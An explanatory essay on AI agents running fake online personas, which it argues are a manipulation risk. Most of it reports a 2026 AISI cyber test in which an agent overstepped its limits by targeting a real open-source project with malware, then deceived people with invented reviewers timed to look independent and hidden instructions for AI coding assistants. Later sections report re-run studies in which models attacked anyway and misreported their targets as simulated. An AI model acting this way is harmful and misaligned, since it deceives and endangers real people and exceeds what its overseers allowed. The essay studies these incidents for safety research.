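# Fake online personas created by AI agents to influence people: the case for treating this as a manipulation risk

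## What fake personas are and how they differ from open persuasion

A fake persona is an online identity that its controller presents as someone else, real or invented. People have run fake personas by hand for years, and AI agents can now run them too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment, to work through many steps towards a goal with little human input. It can register an account, write a biography for it and send messages under the invented name. Some agents have done this on instructions from a state or a company, and at least one did it without being asked, in a UK government test in July 2026.

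An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets its goal and gives it access. A deployed agent is one that a user or organisation runs for its own purposes, rather than one that testers run in an evaluation. A sockpuppet is an extra account that one controller uses to look like an independent supporter. For example, someone who posts a proposal under one name and praises it under two others has two sockpuppets. This creates false consensus, the appearance that several independent people agree when one controller speaks for all of them.

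An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, usually with its source concealed. Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define it as a covert or deceptive effort to influence opinion, whether the message is true or false.

### Fake accounts before language models

Before language models, people had to write what fake accounts posted, which limited the accounts' output and made them easier to detect. Goldstein and colleagues describe how staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and wrote directly to members of both groups. Every such conversation needed a writer who could sound like a local. Investigators caught accounts through a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe.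 Operators who wanted volume used automated accounts, especially between 2014 and 2016, but these tended to post identical text, which made the networks easy to spot. Twitter also changed its formula for trending topics to reduce their effect. Repeated text was a problem in longer writing too. At the Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, the invented journalists began to plagiarise one another, and an editor who had received one of their articles noticed.

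Language models loosen these limits. Scala (2026) points out in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* that a model can word the same message in many ways, so a search for duplicates finds less. In an early demonstration in October 2019, Idaho invited public comment on a change to its Medicaid programme, and a Harvard medical student submitted comments that GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, had written in the voice of ordinary citizens. Goldstein and colleagues report that volunteers could not tell them from human comments. The student still had to do everything except the writing, whereas an agent can also look up the target, open the account and answer the replies. For similar reasons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents may pose a greater manipulation risk than models that only produce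 text.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Open persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind without hiding who is speaking or what interest they have in the outcome. Examples include a company advertising under its own name and a lobbyist who names the client. Open persuasion can be one-sided and very effective. Manipulation depends on how people's minds are changed rather than how much, so evidence that AI systems are becoming more persuasive does not show that they manipulate.

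Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, to achieve some goal, without that person's full awareness or understanding. They define persuasion broadly, including rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority but not force or coercion, so a single message can be both persuasion and manipulation. It is more useful to contrast manipulation with what they call rational persuasion, which is honest, rational argument that leads a person to endorse the new belief authentically. They add that researchers disagree about where to draw the line in practice.

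Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. Persuasion openly appeals to a person's power to decide, and coercion openly removes the acceptable options. Manipulation interferes with the deciding itself, which works only while the target is unaware of it. The standard objection is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure look manipulative but are visible. Susser and colleagues reply that a target who sees the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or knowingly gives in to a bad reason.

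Robert Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" covers cases of visible manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) summarises it as the view that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear, while pressure induces a choice against one's own better judgement. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2022) offers another rival account, which defines manipulation as careless influence, meaning that the manipulator uses whatever works and does not care whether it gives the target a reason.

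The disagreement over what counts as manipulation matters less for fake personas than for nudges or advertising, because fake personas can meet all three definitions. The controller behind the account is hidden, as Susser and colleagues' definition requires. The target is mistaken about who is speaking, which meets Noggle's requirement that the target make a mistake. A controller who chooses sockpuppets because they work, regardless of the merits of the case, is careless in Klenk's sense.

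Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intend the hiding, which fits an operator who orders a set of fake accounts. It is less clear whether this covers an AI agent that invents a supporter without being asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several options, including dropping the requirement of intent, speaking only of "manipulation-like" influence, and tracing the fault to a designer who took too little care. We can avoid choosing among these by defining manipulation as influence that works by getting round a person's judgement, for example by hiding who is speaking and why. Intent then helps determine whom to blame, but it does not change the effect on the target.

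### What the controller hides

A fake persona can hide who is speaking, what they want, and how many independent speakers there are, while open persuasion leaves all three visible.

A speaker's identity matters because people rarely check claims themselves. They consider whether the speaker is likely to know, and what the speaker would lose by being wrong. An account that poses as a nurse gains a nurse's credibility, but the invented nurse has no job or reputation to lose.

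Whose interests a message serves also matters, because people can't trace everything that shapes their choices and so rely on assumptions that are usually reliable. Susser and colleagues give the example of a smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet and assumes that health officials put it there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though the warnings were true.

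Sockpuppets are created to make it look as though more people are speaking than really are. Goldstein and colleagues observe that short posts, taken together, can give readers the impression that many people feel a certain way, and that this requires many speakers. True numbers can influence people too. Unlike a sockpuppet operator, Minnesota gave people a true number when it told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, but Susser and colleagues consider even this plausibly manipulative if the state hid its purpose.

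### A worked example of false consensus

Suppose a reader starts at odds of 1 to 4 that a proposal is sound, which is a probability of 20%. She treats each independent endorsement as doubling the odds. This is sensible if independent reviewers endorse sound proposals twice as often as unsound ones, say 60% of the time against 30%. Bayes' rule then tells her how to update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the endorsement if sound ÷ chance of it if unsound)

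Three independent endorsements raise her odds to 1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or 2 to 1 (67%). One raises them to 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, or 1 to 2 (33%). If she knows that an endorsement comes from the proposer, her odds should stay near 1 to 4 (20%). Proposers back their own proposals whether or not they are sound, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

If the three endorsers are the proposer's sockpuppets, their support justifies only 20% confidence, but the reader has 67%. Her arithmetic is correct. Each comment could mention a real advantage of the proposal, leaving a fact-checker nothing to correct. A real advantage that she had overlooked deserves some weight, but she is wrong to add more because three people seem to have been convinced. The error grows quickly with the number of sockpuppets. Under the same rule, ten turn odds of 1 to 4 into 256 to 1.

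A reader who knows about sockpuppets can protect herself by trusting endorsements less, but she then trusts honest ones less too. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that one controller wrote all three comments, and that such a controller would have written them regardless of merit. The chance of seeing three endorsements is then 0.9 × 0.6³ + 0.1, about 0.29, if the proposal is sound, and 0.9 × 0.3³ + 0.1, about 0.12, if it is not. The ratio falls from 8 to about 2.4, and she ends up 37% confident that the proposal is sound. Three honest strangers now persuade her barely more than one trusted reviewer did. Real supporters lose this influence even when no sockpuppet has posted. Goldstein and colleagues describe the same effect across whole societies, where influence operations that platforms detect, and that persuade nobody, can still make people suspicious of authentic sources.

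### The argument in four premises

The case for treating these personas as a manipulation risk, and not merely as more persuasion, has four premises:

1. AI agents create fake personas, on an operator's orders or without them.
2. The personas get round the judgement of the people they address.
3. They change what those people believe or do.
4. Existing defences do not reliably stop them.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. How often agents create personas and how often defences stop them affect the probability, while how far people change mostly affects the severity. All three are empirical questions. Susser and colleagues would add that manipulation is a "success concept", meaning that, like deceiving but unlike lying, it has to work to count. If it has no effect on the target's decision, it is only an attempt.

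The premise about judgement is mainly conceptual, and it is easy to overstate. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) object to the common inference that a person who was manipulated has lost autonomy. They argue that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a technology undermines autonomy by manipulating people has to test that claim. The premise requires only that a concealed fact distort how the target weighs the evidence, which can happen while the target keeps every power of choice, though some cases challenge even this weaker requirement.

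Pseudonyms are the mildest case. Readers of a pseudonymous blog know that the name is invented, but they can still assume, usually correctly, that one person writes it and holds the views on the page. The writer starts to deceive them when she reviews her own book under the pseudonym, or adds a second pseudonym to agree with the first. Treating ordinary pseudonyms as fake personas would be a serious mistake. Scala warns that activism, satire and journalism appear in the same spaces as manipulation, and that a system which treats every hostile narrative as a threat will police legitimate debate.

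In fiction the speaker does not exist, but the audience knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives drama that plays on the emotions and misdirection in games as plausible examples of manipulation that is not wrong at all. A novel may well change its readers' politics, and its author may have hoped it would. But if someone gives a character from the novel an account on a local forum, where strangers take him for a neighbour, he becomes a fake persona, even if every line he posts comes from the book.

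Disclosed AI characters are harder to classify. Companion apps offer characters with names and life stories, which are not fake personas if the user knows that software writes their lines. But the user may still not know what the company behind the character wants. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence, and note that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations. Disclosing that a character is an AI therefore removes one way of bypassing a person's judgement but may leave others.

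The most difficult case is a fake persona that makes a true argument. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that she ought not to drink tonight. Her friends secretly arrange for her to come across accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues conclude that her friends manipulated her, even though the articles were true and she made a better decision by her own standards.

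That verdict looks too broad for some fake personas. Suppose an agent posing as an independent engineer reports a fault in a program and lists steps that anyone can repeat. A reader who repeats them and sees the fault has no reason to doubt it if she later learns that there was no engineer. Under a test from Alan Strudler, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, influence is manipulative when it works only because the target is unaware of how it came about. The fault report would have worked even if the reader had known that an agent wrote it. But if the agent had instead written "I have used this for a year without trouble", her only reason to believe it would have been that a real engineer said so.

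So the premise holds for testimony, endorsements and headcounts, but not for arguments that the target actually checks. Most messages mix both kinds of content, and busy people check little. How closely they check may depend on who seems to be asking and how many others already seem satisfied.

### Two rival views

Some sceptics accept that fake personas are manipulative but deny that they achieve much. Substantial evidence supports them. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence, as of February 2026, that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world or more effective than manipulation by humans. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found few signs that people had shared the content widely. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, so cheaper writing may change little. Outside the laboratory, people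 also have more to lose from a wrong belief, and they hear competing views. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of an earlier, human-run campaign, which found that contact with Internet Research Agency accounts had no substantial effect on the political attitudes of Twitter users in late 2017.

Sceptics can also object that the worked example overstates the effect of each endorsement, since a stranger's approval may not double the odds. If each endorsement multiplies them by only 1.1, three sockpuppets move the reader from 20% to 25%. This is a fair point about mass audiences, where an operation has to reach many people and shift each of them a little. It is weaker when a single official or editor decides, because an agent can write to that person directly, with almost no effort spent on distribution.

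The other rival view is that fake personas are ordinary misuse or a security failure and need no new category. When an operator orders the personas, the result is an old-fashioned influence operation or fraud with cheaper labour. Scala, who takes the harm seriously, similarly says that AI changed the economics of propaganda and social engineering, which already existed. When an agent creates a persona unasked, somebody has let a program open accounts and message strangers without proper limits or supervision. Security engineers know that failure well, and the remedy is tighter permissions and better logs. Sophie Gibert offers philosophical support with a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most radical available. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some independent right. If she is correct, "fraud" and "impersonation"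 may already name what is wrong with a fake persona, and a new label could draw attention away from existing remedies.

This argument seems largely right for personas that an operator ordered. It is less convincing when an agent with an ordinary task and legitimate access to email decides on its own to deceive people. Nobody misused that agent, and it may have needed all its permissions to do the job. Tighter permissions would limit the damage, but we still wouldn't know why the agent invented a supporter when it could have argued its case openly. How much this matters depends on how often agents deceive people without being told to.

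## Case reports: agents that deceived or pressured people without being told to

There are few public cases of an AI agent deceiving people without being told to. The best documented comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent in one of its tests invented several people and used them to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. AISI had switched off safeguards that normally apply when the public uses these models. Other cases involve deployed agents, but none is as clear an example of an agent inventing a fake persona unasked.

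### The test and its conditions

AISI was measuring how well models can break into computer networks, which it tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model sold for cybersecurity work, accounted for 43 of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

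AISI gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them not to. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not specified what the agents were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

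Agents on the newer, harder range also received the wrong prompt, one written for the older range, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. In the two most serious runs, this error put the agents' intended first target out of bounds, Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test*. An agent that believed the prompt would have concluded that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits.

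### How the agent picked a real project

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent, running on Mythos 5, searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it found a public code repository whose name matched a keyword from the range's fictional setting. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the network records on the agent's own test machine. Both matches were coincidences, and neither developer had any connection to AISI.

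The agent then planned a supply-chain attack, tampering with software to reach the people who use it. It intended to get malicious code into a program that one of the developers maintained, wait for a computer inside the range to install the update, and take over that computer. The plan could not have worked, because the program had nothing to do with the range. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, the code would have compromised other developers working on the project and anyone who later downloaded the installer. Reuters (2026) later identified the program as myNetwork, a network scanner on the code-sharing site GitHub.

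Anyone can propose a change to a project like this by opening a pull request, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it, so the agent had to persuade that person. It collected both developers' email addresses, confirmed that one address was in use, and used the times of the maintainer's past changes to estimate when they would next be online.

### The invented people

The agent registered a GitHub account called miraholt31, using anonymising services to get past the site's checks on new accounts. It then used the account to open a pull request that contained hidden malware. The pull request also fixed a real crash in the program, so the maintainer had a sound reason to want it.

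The agent also emailed both developers under other invented names and sent five file transfers. Gooding reports that two of the transfers carried malware, while the other three were meant only to persuade the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

The agent aimed some of its deception at software. It filed a bug report with hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read the page. It also left a fake automated notice falsely stating that the pull request was approved and only needed merging. AISI's diagram of the attack, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), describes this notice as bait for the next AI agent.

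### The warning and the false reviewer

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request by chance while looking for projects to contribute to. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships over the summer. He posted a warning on the project's page that the change contained hidden malware.

The agent denied this through miraholt31. It then brought in another account, Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. Brandt claimed to use the program, to hit the crash every day, and to have read the code and found no malware. A summary of the agent's reasoning, quoted by Willison, shows that it planned to post this a few minutes after its own denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Afterwards miraholt31 thanked Brandt for the "independent verification".

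This is false consensus in the sense of the worked example above, and the controller's plan survives as evidence. Investigators usually have to infer coordination among fake accounts from outward signs, such as simultaneous posts. The agent chose the delay to prevent that inference.

The software company WorkOS points out that AISI rewrote the GitHub comments before publishing them, keeping their subject, length and tone. The wording of the planning note is also second-hand, because a smaller Anthropic model summarises Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that at one point the summary broke off into a statement refusing to help with social engineering, and then resumed. AISI took this as evidence that the underlying reasoning was deceptive. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since models also refuse harmless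 requests.

When Demir did not back down, the agent changed its story. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it replaced the malware with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. It went through three versions of the malicious code. It also edited its earlier posts, rewrote the record of its changes, and said the malware was left over from private testing. Throughout, it wrote as if it were a wronged contributor, replying at one point, "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). AISI found that the agent also considered starting again under a new identity.

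Demir told Reuters that the two accounts' arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated container and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and both checks supported his suspicion. Running the code briefly gave the agent access to the container, but it did not escape or obtain any credentials. The creator of myNetwork then rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

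### What the exchange says about influence

The personas failed to win over the maintainer, who confirmed that the pull request contained malware and closed it, as SC Media reports. Reuters could not reach the creator of myNetwork for comment, so we do not know whether Lena Brandt had seemed convincing, or whether the creator would have accepted the change if Demir had not spoken up. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

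Demir's doubt is the only direct evidence that the personas influenced anyone. It comes from his own recollection a few weeks later, and the doubt did not last. Still, two strangers who agreed with each other made him waver, even though he had technical evidence for his accusation and was confident enough to make it publicly.

Demir could also check the claim himself, which most targets of false consensus can't do. He didn't have to decide which strangers' testimony to trust, because he could open the file in a safe place and see what the code did. If the argument had been about whether a restaurant was good or whether local people supported a planning application, he would have had only his word against that of two apparently independent people.

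### Discovery and the full count

AISI learned of the incident through its own security monitoring, not from GitHub or Demir. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff looked at what the agent had been doing, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages.

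AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to the one long sequence that included the attack on myNetwork, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The Hacker News warns against treating the two models' counts as rates, since AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions.

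According to OpenAI, as relayed in Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another agent had left behind and tried to route its attack through a public service that would hide it. Neither action involved a fake persona.

Another Mythos 5 run did involve a smaller deception. After GitHub suspended an account the agent had been using, the agent posed as a human to appeal the suspension. Agents in separate runs also took over accounts and credentials that others had left online. An outsider dealing with one of these accounts could therefore have been dealing with several agents in turn, all under the same name.

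AISI did not name Demir or the project when it published its findings on 4 August. Demir had assumed he was arguing with a human hacker, partly because he did not think an AI would lie to real developers. Reuters confirmed his story using archived GitHub messages and emails written at the time, so AISI is not the only source for the main facts.

### How far the deception was unprompted

AISI says it had never before seen deception this severe aimed at a real person in the real world without prompting. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an earlier, much smaller case, in which the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had attacked real systems during tests, but AISI notes that those agents had not deceived people. For example, Anthropic's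 Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, but it published the package directly to a public registry, where there was no reviewer to persuade.

The word "unprompted" needs some qualification. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters. There is a good argument for this view, since AISI had asked the agent to act as an attacker, and attackers routinely deceive people. A company that hires human hackers to test its defences normally agrees in advance which systems they may attack and whether they may trick its staff. The agent had no such agreement, and a faulty prompt had ruled out the route AISI intended.

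AISI accepts that its choices contributed to the incident but argues that they do not fully explain it, because in some runs agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. This is a good answer for unsanctioned behaviour in general, but a weaker one for fake personas. The run with the false reviewer was one of the two most serious, and the agents in both had the faulty prompt. The incident therefore does not show that an agent with a correct prompt would have gone as far.

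It is also unclear whether the agent treated its targets as real people in its reasoning, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. At one point the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but iTnews reports that it still seems to have taken the developers for part of the exercise. The answer matters for explaining the behaviour and deciding how bad it was, but it doesn't change what Demir experienced. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called the behaviour severe.

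Even with these qualifications, the case is significant. The agent was told to break into a simulated network, but it came up with the deception itself. It invented an engineer in Germany, had her vouch for the code, timed her comment to look spontaneous, and kept the deception going after a real person objected.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The deployed agents had ordinary tasks. One of them, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a tool that connects a language model to a user's accounts and programs so the model can act for the user. In February 2026 the agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and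 published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. Shambaugh published the operator's statement on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator gave it little supervision, and when it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it only "you should act more professional".

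The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to be intimidated by humans or AI systems, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks to defeat its safeguards, and the file contained none. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

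Shambaugh put the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI at 5%. The timing supports autonomy. The code change, the attack and the apology all fell within one continuous stretch of 59 hours, and the research and long posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. The operator's statement, with its spelling mistakes, also reads very differently from the agent's posts. However, the operator is anonymous, nobody has published full logs, and the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time during those 59 hours.

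Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario does not matter to most people, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right about the harm, but the scenario matters for the claim that agents do such things unasked. Even Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a one-in-four chance that a human was involved.

The case is also weak evidence about fake personas, because the pressure did not depend on a false identity. MJ Rathbun sounds like a person's name, and it is not clear who chose it, but the agent identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh knew that software had written to him, but he could not see who was running it. The agent did not invent supporters. It pressured him openly by trying to shame him in public. Under Noggle's account this could still be manipulation, if it aimed to make Shambaugh act against his own better judgement.

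### The dating profile and other borderline cases

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, signed up for OpenClaw because he wanted an assistant. He told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". Without being asked, the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. *Hot bots* (Romero, 2026) reports that the profile praised him as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo said that he was looking for love, but that the profile did not show who he really was.

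The agent made this choice itself, although the instruction to join other platforms gave it a lot of discretion. It is less clear whether the agent presented a false person, since Luo exists and the profile was about him. Other users would have known that agents wrote the profiles, but they might reasonably have assumed, wrongly, that Luo had chosen to look for a partner there and had approved the description. He had no matches when Romero wrote about him, so there is no sign that the profile influenced anyone.

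MoltMatch also had a much clearer fake, a profile for "June Wu" that had nine matches and was the third most wanted on the site. Its photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, told Romero that someone had likely linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's photographs, since the site only let agents swipe, match, message and tip. The invented person was therefore probably a human's idea, unlike the profile that an agent made unasked on the same site, which described a real person.

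Another deployed agent comes closer to the AISI case. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that worked under the name Kai Gritun and did not disclose that it was an AI. It opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks, and several well-known projects accepted its code. It then emailed maintainers to offer its services for pay, citing the accepted code as proof of its competence. This agent did present a false person to maintainers, who had reason to think they were dealing with a human programmer. It is not known whether the agent or its operator chose the persona. Maintainers could inspect the code, so accepting it was not necessarily a mistake. But a client who hired Kai Gritun would also have relied on there being someone to hold responsible if the work went wrong.

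### Why the cases do not give a rate

The AISI incident shows that an agent can invent people and use them against a real target without being told to. AISI's logs show how the agent did this, from choosing the target to timing the false review. None of the deployed cases has both a clearly false person and good evidence that the agent chose the deception.

We cannot estimate from case reports how often this happens, even in the test where the number of runs is known. AISI describes one run out of 43 with Mythos 5, or about 2%, in which an agent used a fake reviewer to push a change through. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be from below 0.1% to about 12%. But they were not fully independent, because agents picked up accounts and instructions that others had left online. Any such rate would also apply only to this model on this kind of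 task, with its filters off and some of its prompts wrong.

Nobody knows even how many times deployed agents have been run. Cases become known when a victim or a journalist notices something strange and writes about it, so dramatic failures are more likely to be reported than deceptions that work. The AISI incident shows how easily a case could go uncounted. Demir thought he had caught a human, and without AISI's logs the exchange would have looked like the work of an ordinary hacker with two accounts. A fake reviewer that nobody challenged would have left even less evidence.

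People also sometimes pass off their own actions as those of an agent. The Shamblog cites an early study from Tsinghua University that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. Some seemingly unprompted agent behaviour may therefore be a person's joke or publicity stunt.

Tests allow a better count because their logs exist. The Record reports that AISI has begun searching about 40,000 samples from its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

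## Re-running the July 2026 incident in simulation

AISI's August report did not establish how far the July agent believed its targets were part of the exercise. If the agent had mistaken a real developer for a simulated one, better information should have stopped it. AISI tested this by re-running the attack in simulation and varying what the agent knew. It published the results on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published a separate assessment.

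### How the re-runs worked

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Engineers call this compaction. The July agent worked this way, which let AISI change the agent's information by editing its summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe the procedure:

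1. They took the July transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code, and had it compacted in the usual way.
2. They corrected misleading words in the summary. For example, it had called the developers "personas", and they changed this to "people".
3. They made up to 16 further edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
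4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up realistic responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether the maintainer was real, whether an attack would harm a real person, and whether it was in scope.

Some edits removed false clues, and others added facts, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the agent had found it only through a coincidental keyword match. One edit added a warning about "real-world consequences", and another added that nothing on the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not reach its goal. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. They varied which edits they used so that no single edit would decide the result.

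### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 edits in place.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. This stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

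The set-up behind these results made stopping harder than it sounds. The attack was already under way, and even the edited summary contained a ranked list of next steps for carrying it out, so the instruction not to attack contradicted the rest of the agent's notes. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that such limits would often come in the operator's instructions instead, where a model might give them more weight. They also counted preparing a harmful action as continuing the attack, so not every run they counted ended in a harmful action.

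Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. These were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Models that did stop usually didn't undo what they had already done, such as filing a bug report containing hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

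Depending on the model, it reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked, and many runs contained no sign that it had weighed the harm. A model that acts differently from how it answers may therefore not have considered the victim when it acted. A direct question may prompt it to think about harm that it otherwise ignores.

### The excuses

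When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification. The most common, found in 90% of its answers, treated the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 12% of answers, the model cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. Occasionally it cited a bug report that it had posted itself.

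Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of these justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task. This change suited the attack, but mostly had no evidence to support it. The researchers asked Opus 5 to judge whether the model had seen new evidence of a connection between the maintainer and the test. Opus 5 found such evidence in only one run, evidence against a connection in 18, and no evidence either way in six.

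In the July log, a summary of the agent's reasoning broke off into a refusal to help. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of the re-run transcripts, depending on the model. AISI attributes them to the smaller model that writes the summaries, so they do not show that Mythos 5 itself began to refuse.

### A hundred new scenarios

The re-runs all start from one unusual transcript. To find out whether the behaviour was more general, AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge, a list of permitted targets and a summary of failed attempts. The agent had not yet attacked an outsider, and the summary did not suggest doing so. AISI counted how often each of eight models went on to attack an unrelated software project, with the developers' cyber filters off. Järviniemi and colleagues report these results:

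| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
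| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasoning behind the two zeros differed. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same attitude might carry out an attack.

AISI also recorded how often models created a fake identity and tried to influence a human reviewer, two stages that involve deceiving people. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs (27%) and tried to influence a reviewer in 11 (6%). It ran out of room for text in 153 runs, so it might have gone further with more. The two rates were closer together in the other models.

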